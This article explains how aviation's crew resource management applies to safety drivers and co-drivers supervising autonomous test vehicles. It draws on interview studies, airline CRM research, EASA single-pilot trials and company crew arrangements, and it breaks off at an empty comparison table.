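# Crew resource management for safety drivers in autonomous vehicle testing

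## What safety drivers do and why their task is hard

A safety driver is a trained person who sits in the driver's seat of a test vehicle while software drives it, and who takes control when the software makes a mistake. Developers of self-driving cars and trucks use safety drivers on public roads because a prototype will encounter situations there that its engineers did not foresee, among road users who have not agreed to be part of the test. Some vehicles also carry a co-driver, who usually sits in the front passenger seat. In 2018 Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* described a typical crew as a driver who monitored the surroundings and a co-driver who followed the car's computing system on a laptop and annotated the drive. Several developers have modelled the work of these crews on crew resource management (CRM), aviation's training and procedures for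 using all the people and resources available to a crew to catch and correct errors.

### The system and its supervisor

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, includes in that task steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and responding to objects, planning manoeuvres, and signalling, but not choosing the destination or scheduling the trip.

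SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The important distinction here is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 feature can steer and control speed, but a human still performs part of the driving task and supervises the feature throughout. At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs the whole task. When it reaches its limits, a Level 3 system hands the driving back to a human, while a Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system would have no restrictions on where or when it could drive.

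Test cars are hard to place on this scale. A prototype may have a Level 4 design, yet the person in the driver's seat has to watch it at least as closely as someone driving a Level 2 car would. California classifies the vehicle by its design, so it counts as an autonomous test vehicle whether or not someone is monitoring it. The state calls the person monitoring it an "autonomous vehicle test driver". SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), which covers only prototypes at Levels 3 to 5, uses the term "in-vehicle fallback test driver".

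An ADS also has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day its developer designed it for. Test permits set similar limits. Electrek reported that Nuro, a developer of automated driving software, has a permit to test without a safety driver in California's Santa Clara and San Mateo counties at up to 45 mph, day or night. The area where a system can drive may also shrink. According to AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026), Alphabet's Waymo temporarily restricted its freeway driving that November.

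A takeover transfers control from the ADS to the safety driver. A disengagement occurs when either the human or the system switches off the ADS during a drive. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which announces the results of a year's testing, uses "disengagement" more narrowly to mean that the safety driver took control because of a technology failure or some other concern.

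### One supervised drive

Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers in China for *Work with AI and Work for AI*. From the drivers' accounts, we can piece together how information about a fault on the road reaches the engineers.

The safety driver takes the car to the start of the route manually and engages the ADS. They then keep their fingers lightly around the wheel and one foot over the pedals, as Axios described. The companies in the interviews wanted their drivers to keep perceiving and deciding in parallel with the car, as if they were still driving it. Unlike an ordinary motorist, the driver also has to predict what the car is about to do.

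A test car may approach a low object in its lane without slowing or sounding an alarm. One interviewee's company had warned that the radar often misses such objects. The driver sees the object, expects the car to slow, and notices that it has not. For a moment the driver can't tell whether the car has missed the object or will brake late, because it behaves the same way in both cases until it brakes. The driver stops waiting and brakes. In the systems that 23 of the 26 interviewees worked with, the driver's input shuts off the automation and leaves the driver in manual control.

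The car records the takeover, and engineers study the record to find the defect. The driver therefore has to help produce useful test data as well as keep people safe, and these duties conflict. A driver who brakes at the slightest doubt keeps everybody safe but prevents the engineers from seeing what the car would have done. Some companies in the interviews therefore asked their drivers to be less quick to intervene, while others told them to take over as soon as anything felt wrong. Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system in 2018, taught a "no heroes" policy, according to Axios.

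Drivers eventually get a new software version back, often with only a rough account of what has changed. One interviewee recalled that after an engineer promised a fault was fixed, the vehicle nearly hit an obstacle during the test of the fix.

When an automated driving system (ADS) misses an object, the failure is silent, meaning that it comes with no warning and the driver must notice it unaided. If the system instead detects a fault, such as the loss of a sensor, and sounds an alert, even a distracted driver has a cue to act. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* uses this difference to separate two roles: a "decider", who responds to the automation's requests for help and need not watch continuously, and a "supervisor", who must notice trouble without being prompted. Safety drivers are supervisors, even in a car that announces most of its faults, because they cannot know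 whether the next fault will be announced.

Many takeovers fit neither case. According to Axios, drivers typically intervened when they judged a situation to be tricky, before anything had failed, so nobody on board learned whether the car would have handled it.

### Why better systems are harder to watch

Early prototypes make enough mistakes to keep a driver busy. In a hypothetical example, a driver covers 120 miles a day in a car that needs intervention every 10 miles, and so practises correcting its mistakes twelve times a day. If engineers improve the car until it needs intervention only once every 10,000 miles, the same driver waits about 83 working days, or roughly four months, for a single event. During those months, nothing goes wrong when the driver's attention lapses, which encourages inattention, but the driver has no more time to respond when the event comes than before.

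Psychologists call one part of the problem vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch. Another part is automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system too little, typically because it rarely fails. Vigilance decrement develops within a single period of watching, whereas complacency can build up over weeks of the system working well and be present from the first minute of a shift.

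A better system can make testing safer even if the driver becomes less attentive. The risk to the public is roughly the rate of failures multiplied by the share of them that the driver misses. If the early car fails every 10 miles and its driver misses one failure in a hundred, the driver misses one every 1,000 miles. If the improved car fails every 10,000 miles and its driver misses half of the failures, the driver misses one every 20,000 miles, which is still 20 times better. Smaller improvements can make testing more dangerous. If the failure rate halves but the share the driver misses triples, the risk rises by half, although every engineering measure shows progress. The risk therefore depends heavily on how steeply attention falls as the system improves, and on whether anything in the car can help the driver stay attentive.

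The best-known lapse is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Axios reported that the car's operator was believed to be watching a television show on a phone. Many companies concluded that full autonomy was safest because it is so difficult for people to pay attention when they aren't driving. Koopman argues that it is unjust to scapegoat an operator whose job makes a mistake inevitable.

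### From two people to none

Test programmes usually remove staff from the vehicle in stages. An early prototype carries a safety driver and a co-driver. Later, the safety driver works alone. Some developers then keep an employee on board as an observer without full controls. In the final stage, the vehicle carries only passengers.

California has written part of this sequence into law. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, and then without one, before it may apply for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and none of the legal steps depends on having a co-driver. California will be the only state to set a mileage condition, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley,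 *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The summary also cites research that puts the distance needed to demonstrate safety statistically at hundreds of millions of miles or more. At the invented rate of one rescue per 10,000 miles, there would be about five rescues in 50,000 miles.

Nuro's programme with Uber and the carmaker Lucid has just moved from the first of these steps to the second. According to *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026), Nuro began testing Lucid's Gravity SUVs in the Bay Area and Houston in December 2025, always with an operator in the driver's seat. Uber employees could hail the cars from April 2026, still with a safety driver, and the driverless permit came in May. Nuro also tested without a driver on a closed course in Las Vegas, where it simulated encounters with pedestrians and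 with vehicles that failed to yield. On 24 November the partners announced that they had started driverless tests on public roads in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. According to *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026), employees will ride next, and the public in the first quarter of 2027. Nuro is one of only six companies that may test without a driver in California, according to Faisal.

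Tesla's use of safety staff varies by city and vehicle. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* reports that drivers still supervise its Bay Area cars because of California's rules, while the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals for a person to take over with, reached Austin in September 2026 and Dallas in November. Elon Musk announced the withdrawal of safety staff from Tesla's other Austin cars around January 2026, but signs that the whole local service was running without them appeared only in August, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), a Chinese account of data from an independent tracking site. Bonk (2026) was similarly tentative in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

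Waymo is furthest along. By 2018 it had permission to test without a safety driver in California and Arizona, and Maxwell puts its current fleet at about 4,000 vehicles in more than a dozen metropolitan areas. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas.

It is harder to tell which developers still send out two people. Their announcements are mostly about the driver's seat, and it is unclear from Faisal's account of Nuro whether the operator was alone.

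### The job from the inside

After a field visit to watch drivers at work, Chu and colleagues interviewed 24 men and two women remotely between March and July 2022, for about an hour each. The drivers came from eight companies and had six months to five and a half years of experience in the job, all with Level 3 or Level 4 cars. Two or three researchers coded each transcript, and the team grouped the codes into themes. The team recruited the drivers through professional groups, social platforms, personal contacts and referrals, so the counts are not representative of all safety drivers.

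The drivers' accounts of their workload contradicted the laboratory findings. Twenty-four of them said that supervising took much more attention than driving by hand. Few reported that their attention sagged over a long drive, and some felt that it sharpened, but the work left them exhausted at the end of the day. Chu and colleagues offer several explanations: the drivers usually had no more than an hour at the wheel before a break, city streets are rarely monotonous, and a lapse could endanger the drivers themselves. They also acknowledge that drivers may not have wanted to admit to neglecting their duty. People are also bad at noticing their own lapses. The interviews are good evidence that the drivers were trying hard, but they don't show how many faults the drivers would have caught.

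Drivers took time to trust the car. One was scared to get in at first but comfortable within days. Another needed about a year to know the car well, and each software update could make that knowledge unreliable. Yet 21 of the 26 drivers said they would rather take control in a risky situation, even if the car's decision might be right. This describes what drivers do once they sense danger, which may happen late in a silent failure, so it doesn't rule out complacency. One driver also admitted letting the car's odd behaviour continue on an empty road to see what it would do.

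The cars stopped so readily that drivers had to watch for vehicles about to hit them from behind. Other motorists braked in front of the cars on purpose to see how they would react. One interviewee prayed every morning to come home safely. Drivers also worried about being blamed. When the ADS broke a traffic law, the safety driver got the points on their licence, and two-thirds of the group thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly. One said that a driver who takes over just before a crash may have helped to cause it, but has failed in their duty if they don't take over.

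These drivers worked either alone or with one or more engineers, who were in the car to work on the software. One driver said his engineer was so busy that the engineer taught him some code to get help with the tuning. A second person in the car could therefore add to the driver's tasks without helping to watch the road. Some drivers also found it hard to speak up. One avoided asking a superior simple questions for fear of seeming incompetent. Another sometimes had a theory about what was wrong with the car but, not being an engineer, waited to be certain before sharing it.

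## Crew resource management in aviation and how a test car differs from a cockpit

CRM began as an attempt to get airline crew members to voice their doubts, which some in the 1970s kept to themselves. Some of the safety drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed also kept quiet about their doubts. How much of CRM applies to a test car depends on what the training actually changed and whether those changes work outside a cockpit.

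### From captains' manners to crews' errors

By the end of the 1960s, mechanical failures had become rare enough that crew error caused most new airline accidents. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center and San José State University, Shively, Lachter and colleagues trace the problem to how the job had grown. The first airline captains worked alone and had to be self-reliant. Larger aircraft needed more people in the cockpit, but each still concentrated on an individual task.

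In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 became so absorbed in a faulty landing-gear indicator that nobody noticed the aircraft descending until it was too late to prevent a crash. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off in fog while a Pan Am jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, the captain said it was, and the engineer did not press him. The collision killed 583 people. In December 1978 the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, working on a landing-gear problem, until the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

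The Eastern crew failed to monitor the flight, but at Tenerife and Portland someone in the cockpit at least suspected the danger and did not get the captain to act on it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, blamed the Portland crash partly on both the captain's failure to accept input from junior crew members and the flight engineer's lack of assertiveness.

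*The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) traces the training in the United States to Resource Management on the Flightdeck, a workshop NASA held for the airlines in 1979. Researchers there attributed most of the human error in air crashes to failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. United started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981, with help from consultants who trained corporate managers. Pilots attended an intensive seminar in which they diagnosed their own managerial style. Many courses of the period also included games unrelated to flying, such as ranking supplies for a party lost on the Moon. The training was meant to make captains less authoritarian and juniors more assertive, though some pilots called it "charm school".

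Later courses focused more on flight operations. Delta's course taught briefing, decision-making and ways to break a chain of errors. Around that time, the name changed from "cockpit" to "crew" resource management. In 1990 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to offer airlines more freedom over their training if every crew received CRM training and practised whole flights in a simulator. Some airlines wrote CRM behaviour into their checklists.

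Helmreich and colleagues thought that the purpose of CRM had been lost over time. When they asked crews what CRM was, a typical answer was "Training to make us work together better", which didn't explain why crews should do so. They saw the purpose as managing error. Even good pilots make mistakes, so a crew needs ways to avoid them, to catch those that still happen before they take effect, and to limit the damage from those it misses. They give the example of a wrong waypoint in the flight computer, which could fly an aircraft into the ground. A careful briefing on the approach makes the wrong entry less likely. If one pilot still makes it, the other can catch it by checking the entry before the computer acts on it. If both miss it, a crew that keeps comparing its position with the plan can still turn away in time.

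Threat and error management, the current version of this idea, also has crews look for dangers they did not create, such as bad weather. It also changed what airlines expected of individuals. According to Shively and colleagues, airlines had previously expected near-perfect performance, so pilots had reason to play down their mistakes. A crew that expects mistakes can mention them with less embarrassment.

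### What a crew does

An airline crew has a pilot flying, who controls the aircraft by hand or through the autopilot, and a pilot monitoring, who checks the flight and speaks up about deviations. A captain and first officer typically swap these roles from one flight to the next, so a junior pilot often has the job of checking a senior one.

The two pilots coordinate through a routine called "verbalize, verify, monitor." Before changing an autopilot mode, the pilot flying states the intended change. The pilot monitoring compares it with the plan and agrees or objects. The pilot flying then makes the change, and both watch whether the aircraft responds as expected. Crews use the same routine on the ground at an unfamiliar airport, where the pilot steering names each turn well before reaching it. The routine can stop an error before it takes effect, as long as the pilot has time to speak before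 acting.

Callouts are short, agreed phrases that report a hazard, a system state or an action. During a landing approach, the pilot monitoring calls out certain heights and any excess speed. Both pilots know which calls to expect, so a pilot who hears nothing at the usual height has reason to check on their colleague.

In closed-loop communication, the receiver repeats the message and the sender checks the repetition, which guards against mishearing. If a controller clears an aircraft to 27,000 feet and the pilot reads back 26,000, the controller can correct the mistake immediately. But a correct read-back does not guarantee a correct action. Pilots in a simulator study by Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, raised the case of a pilot who reads back a heading correctly but then sets it wrongly in the autopilot. Only someone watching the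 instruments would catch the error.

Graded assertiveness gives a junior crew member in the position of the flight engineer at Portland a series of steps, each harder to ignore than the one before. They might ask how much fuel remains, then say that they are worried about it, then state that the aircraft must land now. If the captain still does not respond, they take control. Agreeing on the steps in advance matters because a subordinate who has only hinted at a problem may feel that they have done their part.

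The FAA introduced the sterile cockpit rule in 1981 to protect the crew's attention. The rule bars airline crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during taxi, take-off and landing, and in all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise.

Before a flight, the crew holds a briefing to name the threats it expects, including internal ones such as an inexperienced colleague, and to agree what to do about them. Crews brief again when conditions change and review the flight afterwards. They use checklists to make sure they have completed the steps that safety depends on. These habits and standard procedures allow pilots who have never met to operate an aircraft together within a short time.

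Full airline crews practise these skills in simulator sessions that cover a complete flight and include faults. The pilots have to diagnose the problem, divide the work and talk to air traffic control while still flying the aircraft, as they would in service.

Non-punitive reporting provides examples for training. American Airlines, with the pilots' union and the FAA, set up a confidential programme that let pilots report their own errors without risking their jobs. Helmreich and colleagues write that it received almost 6,000 reports in two years. They would not extend the same protection to wilful violations.

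### What the training changes

Evaluators of training often use Donald Kirkpatrick's four levels: whether trainees liked the course, whether they learned from it, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organisation gets the result it wanted, which for CRM is fewer accidents. The evidence that CRM training works is good at the lower levels but weak at the last.

*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and changed their behaviour as intended, but the review could not establish whether flying had become safer. *Does crew resource management training work?* (Salas and colleagues, 2006) reviewed another 28 accounts, including some from medicine and offshore oil. Trainees still reacted well, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, both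 between and within industries, and the effect on safety remained unknown. When CRM is being considered for another industry, these mixed results deserve more weight than the better ones from cockpits.

*Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008), a meta-analysis of 16 evaluations, found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. The sample is small, and attitude questionnaires partly measure whether trainees have learned which answers the instructor wants.

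Behaviour is a better measure, but a crew can coordinate well in a simulator test because its members know that an examiner is grading them. Helmreich and colleagues therefore preferred audits in which an observer rode along on ordinary flights and the pilots' licences were not at stake. These audits showed that CRM changed behaviour if the airline combined it with full-crew simulator sessions and repeated the training. They also showed that at several airlines that taught pilots to fly by hand in busy airspace rather than reprogram the flight computer, a significant share of pilots reprogrammed it anyway.

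The effect also fades. Helmreich and colleagues surveyed pilots at two large American airlines several years after the initial course and found that acceptance of some basic concepts had declined, even though training had continued. The researchers suspected that the training lacked support from managers and examiners, and that airlines had stretched the courses to fit too many kinds of staff. Every airline also had a few pilots who rejected CRM outright, and remedial training did little for them.

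Airline accidents are too rare to show whether CRM prevents them. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and has one accident per million flights. It should expect five accidents in the ten years before it introduces CRM and, if the training halves the risk, two or three in the ten years after. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, and the airline will also have bought better aircraft over those twenty years. Military flying has more accidents, but O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, found no evidence that CRM had affected the mishap rate in US naval aviation between 1997 and 2007, even though the aviators knew the material and thought well of it.

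The remaining evidence is indirect. In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers, 1978 Through 1990* (1994), the NTSB examined 37 accidents in which the crew's actions had played a part. In 31 of them, crew members had failed to monitor or challenge one another's errors. The captain was flying in more than 80 percent of the accidents, although captains fly only about half the time. First officers may be worse at challenging captains than captains are at correcting first officers, but captains may also keep the difficult flights for themselves. Where the NTSB had the records, 73 percent of the accidents happened on the pilots' first day together. The review can't show how often monitoring works, because it covers only accidents and so leaves out flights on which the second pilot caught the error in time.

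*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports observations made from the spare cockpit seat on 60 ordinary flights by three airlines. The observers recorded 899 departures from correct procedure, or about 15 per flight. The two-pilot crews caught and corrected only 18 percent of them, even though the pilots were professionals who knew they were being watched. Most of the departures had no consequences, so this figure is not the share of dangerous errors that crews catch.

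CRM probably prevents some accidents, since crews in accidents often failed at the skills it teaches, and training improves those skills for a while. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many accidents it prevents, so test programmes have no aviation figure to use.

### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider allowing only one pilot at the controls for part of a flight. EASA's rules require two pilots at their stations in all commercial jets and in any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Under the proposal, one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other slept. The argument for it is that cockpits are already highly automated and that better automation could do much of the second pilot's work. Short absences are also normal, and pilots may already take a controlled rest of up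 to 45 minutes, but the new solo periods would last two hours or more.

The agency commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as flying with two. For one part of it, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Each crew flew two scenarios, one with a passenger whose medical condition got worse and the other with a double hydraulic failure. The captain left the cockpit and the first officer flew alone. After being called back, the captain was supposed to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes, to represent grogginess after sleep.

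Most of the first officers coped well with the medical case, but one chose to divert to a closed airport. Explaining the situation to the returning captain was enough to make him realise this without being corrected, and the researchers suggest that pilots flying alone should also explain their reasoning aloud. During the hydraulic failure, three first officers rated their mental workload between 8 and 10, close to their limit. One switched off the autopilot by accident and noticed only because it triggered another warning.

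In the hydraulic scenario, six of the nine captains began to help before their 15 minutes were up. First officers worried that in real life they would hesitate to wake a captain without a good reason, which is again a problem of rank. Crews also made errors with both pilots present. Three crews left the engines' reverse thrust out of their landing calculations and flew about an hour further to a longer runway, despite a warning to land as soon as possible. The researchers couldn't establish whether this was a choice or an oversight. Nine crews are enough to reveal hazards but too few to show how common those hazards would be.

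Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, combined these sessions with interviews, a survey of pilots, literature reviews and another simulator experiment. In that experiment, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The report concludes that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". No available sensor monitors a pilot as well as a second pilot, who notices closing eyes or changing skin colour and can ask a question. The researchers also found no replacement for cross-checking, because a person who checks their own work can make the same mistake twice.

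The researchers couldn't judge some of the systems manufacturers were counting on, because the manufacturers had not supplied the details, so this result doesn't prove that solo cruise is dangerous. EASA now wants developers to prove such technology in two-pilot cockpits before it considers removing a pilot. Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency has moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. The transport unions behind the ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* campaign oppose any reduction in crew and call it "cost-cutting sold as innovation". In their final report, however, Rutten and colleagues expect no savings unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts.

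Some models of the Cessna Citation, a small business jet, require two pilots, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to grant training providers exemptions that let them qualify pilots to fly these jets alone. The FAA cancelled the exemptions on 25 September 2026, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with their conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). According to a machine-written summary attached to the article, Citations flown by one pilot have twice the accident rate of those flown by two. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't isolate the effect of the second pilot, because some of the solo pilots may not have had the required training.

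EASA puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to remove the second pilot from a cockpit, but none of California's steps towards driverless operation requires a developer to show that one safety driver is as safe as two people.

### What survives the move to a car

Some test programmes have openly borrowed from the cockpit, even calling the second crew member a co-pilot. That title can mislead. In the typical crew Axios described, the co-driver worked at a laptop. A pilot monitoring also has paperwork, but their main duty is to check the flight and the person flying it. Whether a co-driver has that duty depends on their instructions.

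The most obvious difference is that a car crew usually has less time to react. Rutten and colleagues cite a simulation in which pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect that a colleague was incapacitated. A car at 45 mph covers more than a mile in that time. Pilots also face emergencies that allow only seconds, such as an engine failure on take-off, and they prepare for these by agreeing beforehand what each will do. At many airlines, either pilot can call for an approach to be abandoned, and the pilot flying must comply first and discuss it later. A car crew could treat a co-driver's call to take over in the same way. This would lead to more unnecessary takeovers, which lose test data and can surprise the driver behind.

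Those seconds are too short for graded assertiveness, or for stating an intention and waiting for agreement. Both can still be useful when there is more time. A co-driver who thinks the driver is tired, or that the car has behaved oddly all morning, has time to raise it politely and then to insist. Briefings work as well as they do in aviation, since they take place while the car is parked. The sterile cockpit rule also carries over, but a city street has no equivalent of cruise, so a programme would have to ban non-essential talk whenever the ADS is engaged or define the busy stretches in advance.

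Both pilots have a full set of flight controls, but a co-driver usually has no steering wheel or pedals and so cannot take control, the last step of graded assertiveness. Such a co-driver can notice faults the driver misses but must rely on the driver to act on them. In an invented example, a driver working alone misses 10 of every 100 faults. If a co-driver notices half of those, and the driver responds in time to half of the co-driver's calls, the misses fall to 7.5. If the co-driver could brake in time for every fault they noticed, the misses would fall to 5. The example assumes that the two people's lapses are unrelated, which experiments on people monitoring in pairs call into question.

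Pilots also see largely the same instruments, so either can check what the other has read. In a car with a laptop, the information is split between the driver and co-driver. The driver may see a pedestrian but not what the software has detected, while the co-driver may be able to see that the software has not registered the pedestrian. A callout can combine what each person sees, but the co-driver cannot watch the road while looking down at the laptop.

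The difference in automation may matter more than the layout of the controls. An autopilot mostly follows instructions that the crew has entered, so checking an entry before the computer acts on it is a strong defence. An ADS chooses its own manoeuvres from what its sensors detect, so when it fails to detect a low object in the lane, there is no entry to check. Of the three defences that Helmreich and colleagues describe, the crew can still use avoidance, for instance by briefing the known weaknesses of the current software and choosing a route to suit. They can trap an error only in the moment between the car's first wrong move, or its failure to move, and the driver's takeover. Pilots have a habit of reprogramming when they should be flying, and a driver can make a similar mistake by trying to work out what the software is doing before braking.

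The two jobs also differ in licensing and training. An American airline pilot generally needs 1,500 hours of flying for the required licence, then training on the specific aircraft type and regular checks for the rest of their career. A safety driver typically has an ordinary driving licence and a company course that lasts weeks. CRM in aviation therefore builds on training and experience that a test programme has to provide itself. Full-crew simulator practice transfers well in principle, since a company can stage silent failures in a driving simulator or on a closed track and watch how both people respond. Repetition would matter at least as much as it does for pilots, because pilots' attitudes slipped even with refresher courses, and a test vehicle also changes with every software update.

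An airline captain has legal authority over the flight, and CRM teaches junior crew to challenge the captain. In a test car, the safety driver is responsible for control, but the other person may be an engineer with higher status in the company and an interest in letting the car continue. The safety driver then needs the assertiveness training, so that they can take over without asking and refuse a request to let the software run. Argo AI's "no heroes" policy gave drivers some support for doing this. If the co-driver is a colleague of equal grade, the difficulty of challenging a superior largely disappears, although friends may also be reluctant to criticise each other.

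Pilots who have just met know what to expect from each other because aviation has a common phraseology and airlines train their crews in standard procedures. A test car crew can have the same shared expectations within one company if everyone learns the same phrases. A driver who changes employer may have to unlearn some of them, which is a risk when a word must prompt immediate action. Buying a ready-made course from an airline would be a poor substitute for developing one. Even among American airlines, courses from elsewhere had less impact than those an airline had built around its own operation, and courses exported to other countries did even worse.

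Checklints need the least adaptation, at least before and after the drive. Non-punitive reporting needs the most outside help, because a company can promise not to discipline a driver who admits to a lapse but can't promise that the police won't penalise them. The FAA was a partner in the American Airlines programme, whereas the drivers in Chu and colleagues' interviews received the penalty points when the software broke a traffic law.

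### Treating the automation as a crew member

Shively and colleagues propose extending CRM to automation. They think automation is becoming capable enough to work as a teammate, so designers should give it the CRM skills that airlines teach pilots. Their proposal is for aircraft, and they mention self-driving cars only as examples of automation that fails outside the conditions it was built for. But a safety driver and an ADS already share a task in much the way they describe.

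The two main mechanisms are bi-directional communication and working agreements. Bi-directional communication would let the pilot query the automation and give it information that its sensors lack, while the automation would display its reasons and level of confidence. Working agreements would set out in advance who does what, and under which conditions. For example, the automation might have authority to follow a route unless it detects a hazard, when it would need the pilot's confirmation to continue. The agreement could also specify when the automation should alert the pilot, with a threshold to keep it from proposing a new course every time the wind shifts.

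The pilot and the automation would also monitor each other. The automation would check whether the pilot was keeping up with the flight, perhaps using sensors for gaze and heart rate, and might take control in extreme cases. In a test car, a driver monitoring system already does a small part of this by detecting when the driver looks away or becomes drowsy.

The idea is of limited use against silent failures. An agreement that the automation will alert the human to hazards doesn't help when the automation fails to detect one, and a confidence display may show high confidence in a mistaken picture of the road. Shively and colleagues don't test their proposal in an experiment, and they leave several problems open, including how automation could get the attention of a person who isn't listening. They also hope that people will eventually trust an automated teammate in many of the ways they trust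 a human one. That much trust would be dangerous in a safety driver, whose job is to catch the errors of a system that has not yet been shown to be trustworthy.

As part of their proposal, Shively and colleagues want humans and automation to brief each other before a flight. A test car team could do this without new software if the engineers gave the automation's side of the briefing. The engineers know what changed in the latest version, which faults they believe they have fixed and which they are still looking for. The drivers in Chu and colleagues' study often went out with only a rough account of these details.

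## How driver and co-driver divide the work

A briefing on the latest software helps a crew only if somebody on board is watching for problems the software might cause. A supervised drive involves six jobs: watching the road, watching the system's picture of the road, keeping hands and feet ready at the controls, navigating, logging events and talking to base. Several of these require looking at different things, and one person cannot look at them all at once. This is the main reason for carrying a second person, but that person's other jobs also limit how much of the road they can watch.

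### The jobs on board

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection* (2019), a voluntary industry guide, gives the safety driver a single responsibility, to operate the vehicle safely. The driver has to anticipate failures and control the vehicle when one occurs. The same person should therefore watch the road and stay ready at the controls. Someone in another seat who sees a fault can help only by warning the driver, unless they have their own controls.

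The system's model of the road usually appears on a laptop. The *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* that truck developer Aurora published in December 2022 describes a display showing the vehicle and the other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, lanes and traffic lights around it. Someone following such a display may spot a mistake before the vehicle acts on it, such as a parked car placed in the wrong lane. An object that the system has missed doesn't appear on the screen, so to catch the error the person has to compare the screen with the view through the windscreen.

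The driver needs directions after a takeover, even though the vehicle follows its own route when driving itself. Somebody also has to notice when conditions are about to fall outside the operational design domain (ODD). Aurora's dispatchers checked the weather along the route before a trip, and its operators learned the limits of the ODD so they could take over in conditions the system was known not to handle.

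The vehicle records what its sensors detected and what it did, but not why the driver was worried. The crew adds the reason in a note so that engineers can tell a real defect from a cautious takeover. Contact with base matters most after a crash, when the crew needs help and the company needs to know what happened.

### Who did what at each company

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), returned to public roads in December 2018 with two people in the front of each car. It had switched to one operator in 2017 and reversed that decision after the Tempe crash. Uber ATG's *Public Safety Officials and First Responders’ Guide* (2019) calls both people Mission Specialists but gives them separate duties. The Pilot, behind the wheel, was "solely focused on ensuring safe operation of the vehicle". The Co-Pilot, in the right front seat, monitored the system and annotated its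 behaviour on a laptop.

A tablet in the centre of the dashboard took over some of the remaining work by showing turn-by-turn directions and a coloured banner that indicated whether the car was in manual mode, ready to engage or driving itself. The Pilot did not have to touch the tablet while driving, and its functions were restricted above 5 mph. The Co-Pilot's laptop was meant for use while the car was moving.

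Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving unit, also put two testers in every car in 2018. According to TechRadar's *How GM Cruise trains the humans who operate its self-driving cars*, the driver had to keep both hands on the wheel at all times and could give feedback only by speaking, while the co-driver monitored the system and reported the data. Speaking let the driver contribute to the record without looking away from the road.

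Aurora, which bought Uber's unit in January 2021, also uses the titles pilot and co-pilot. The co-pilot uses the laptop to monitor what the system perceives, annotates the log and tells the pilot about anything unusual, so the role involves safety as well as note-taking. Both crew members can see a light bar on the instrument panel that is green when the system is driving and turns red when it has a fault, so neither has to ask which mode the truck is in.

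Argo AI and TuSimple chose their second crew member differently. Argo AI, which closed in October 2022, treated its left and right seats as interchangeable, so each person knew both jobs. TuSimple, a truck developer that wound down its American operations at the end of 2023, paired a driver with a software technician. A co-driver who knows both jobs can more easily judge what the driver needs to hear and relieve a tired colleague. A technician will probably understand the software's faults better, but may be slower to recognise a traffic hazard and may not be qualified to drive the truck.

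The table compares the schemes of Uber, Cruise and Aurora with Tesla's first arrangement in Austin, where the only employee in the car sat in the front passenger seat. "Unspecified" means that the published description did not assign the job to anyone.

| Job | Uber, from December 2018 | Cruise, 2018 | Aurora with a co-pilot, 2022 and 2025 | Aurora with a pilot alone, 2025 | Tesla in Austin, June to August 2025 |
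|---|---|---|---|---|---|
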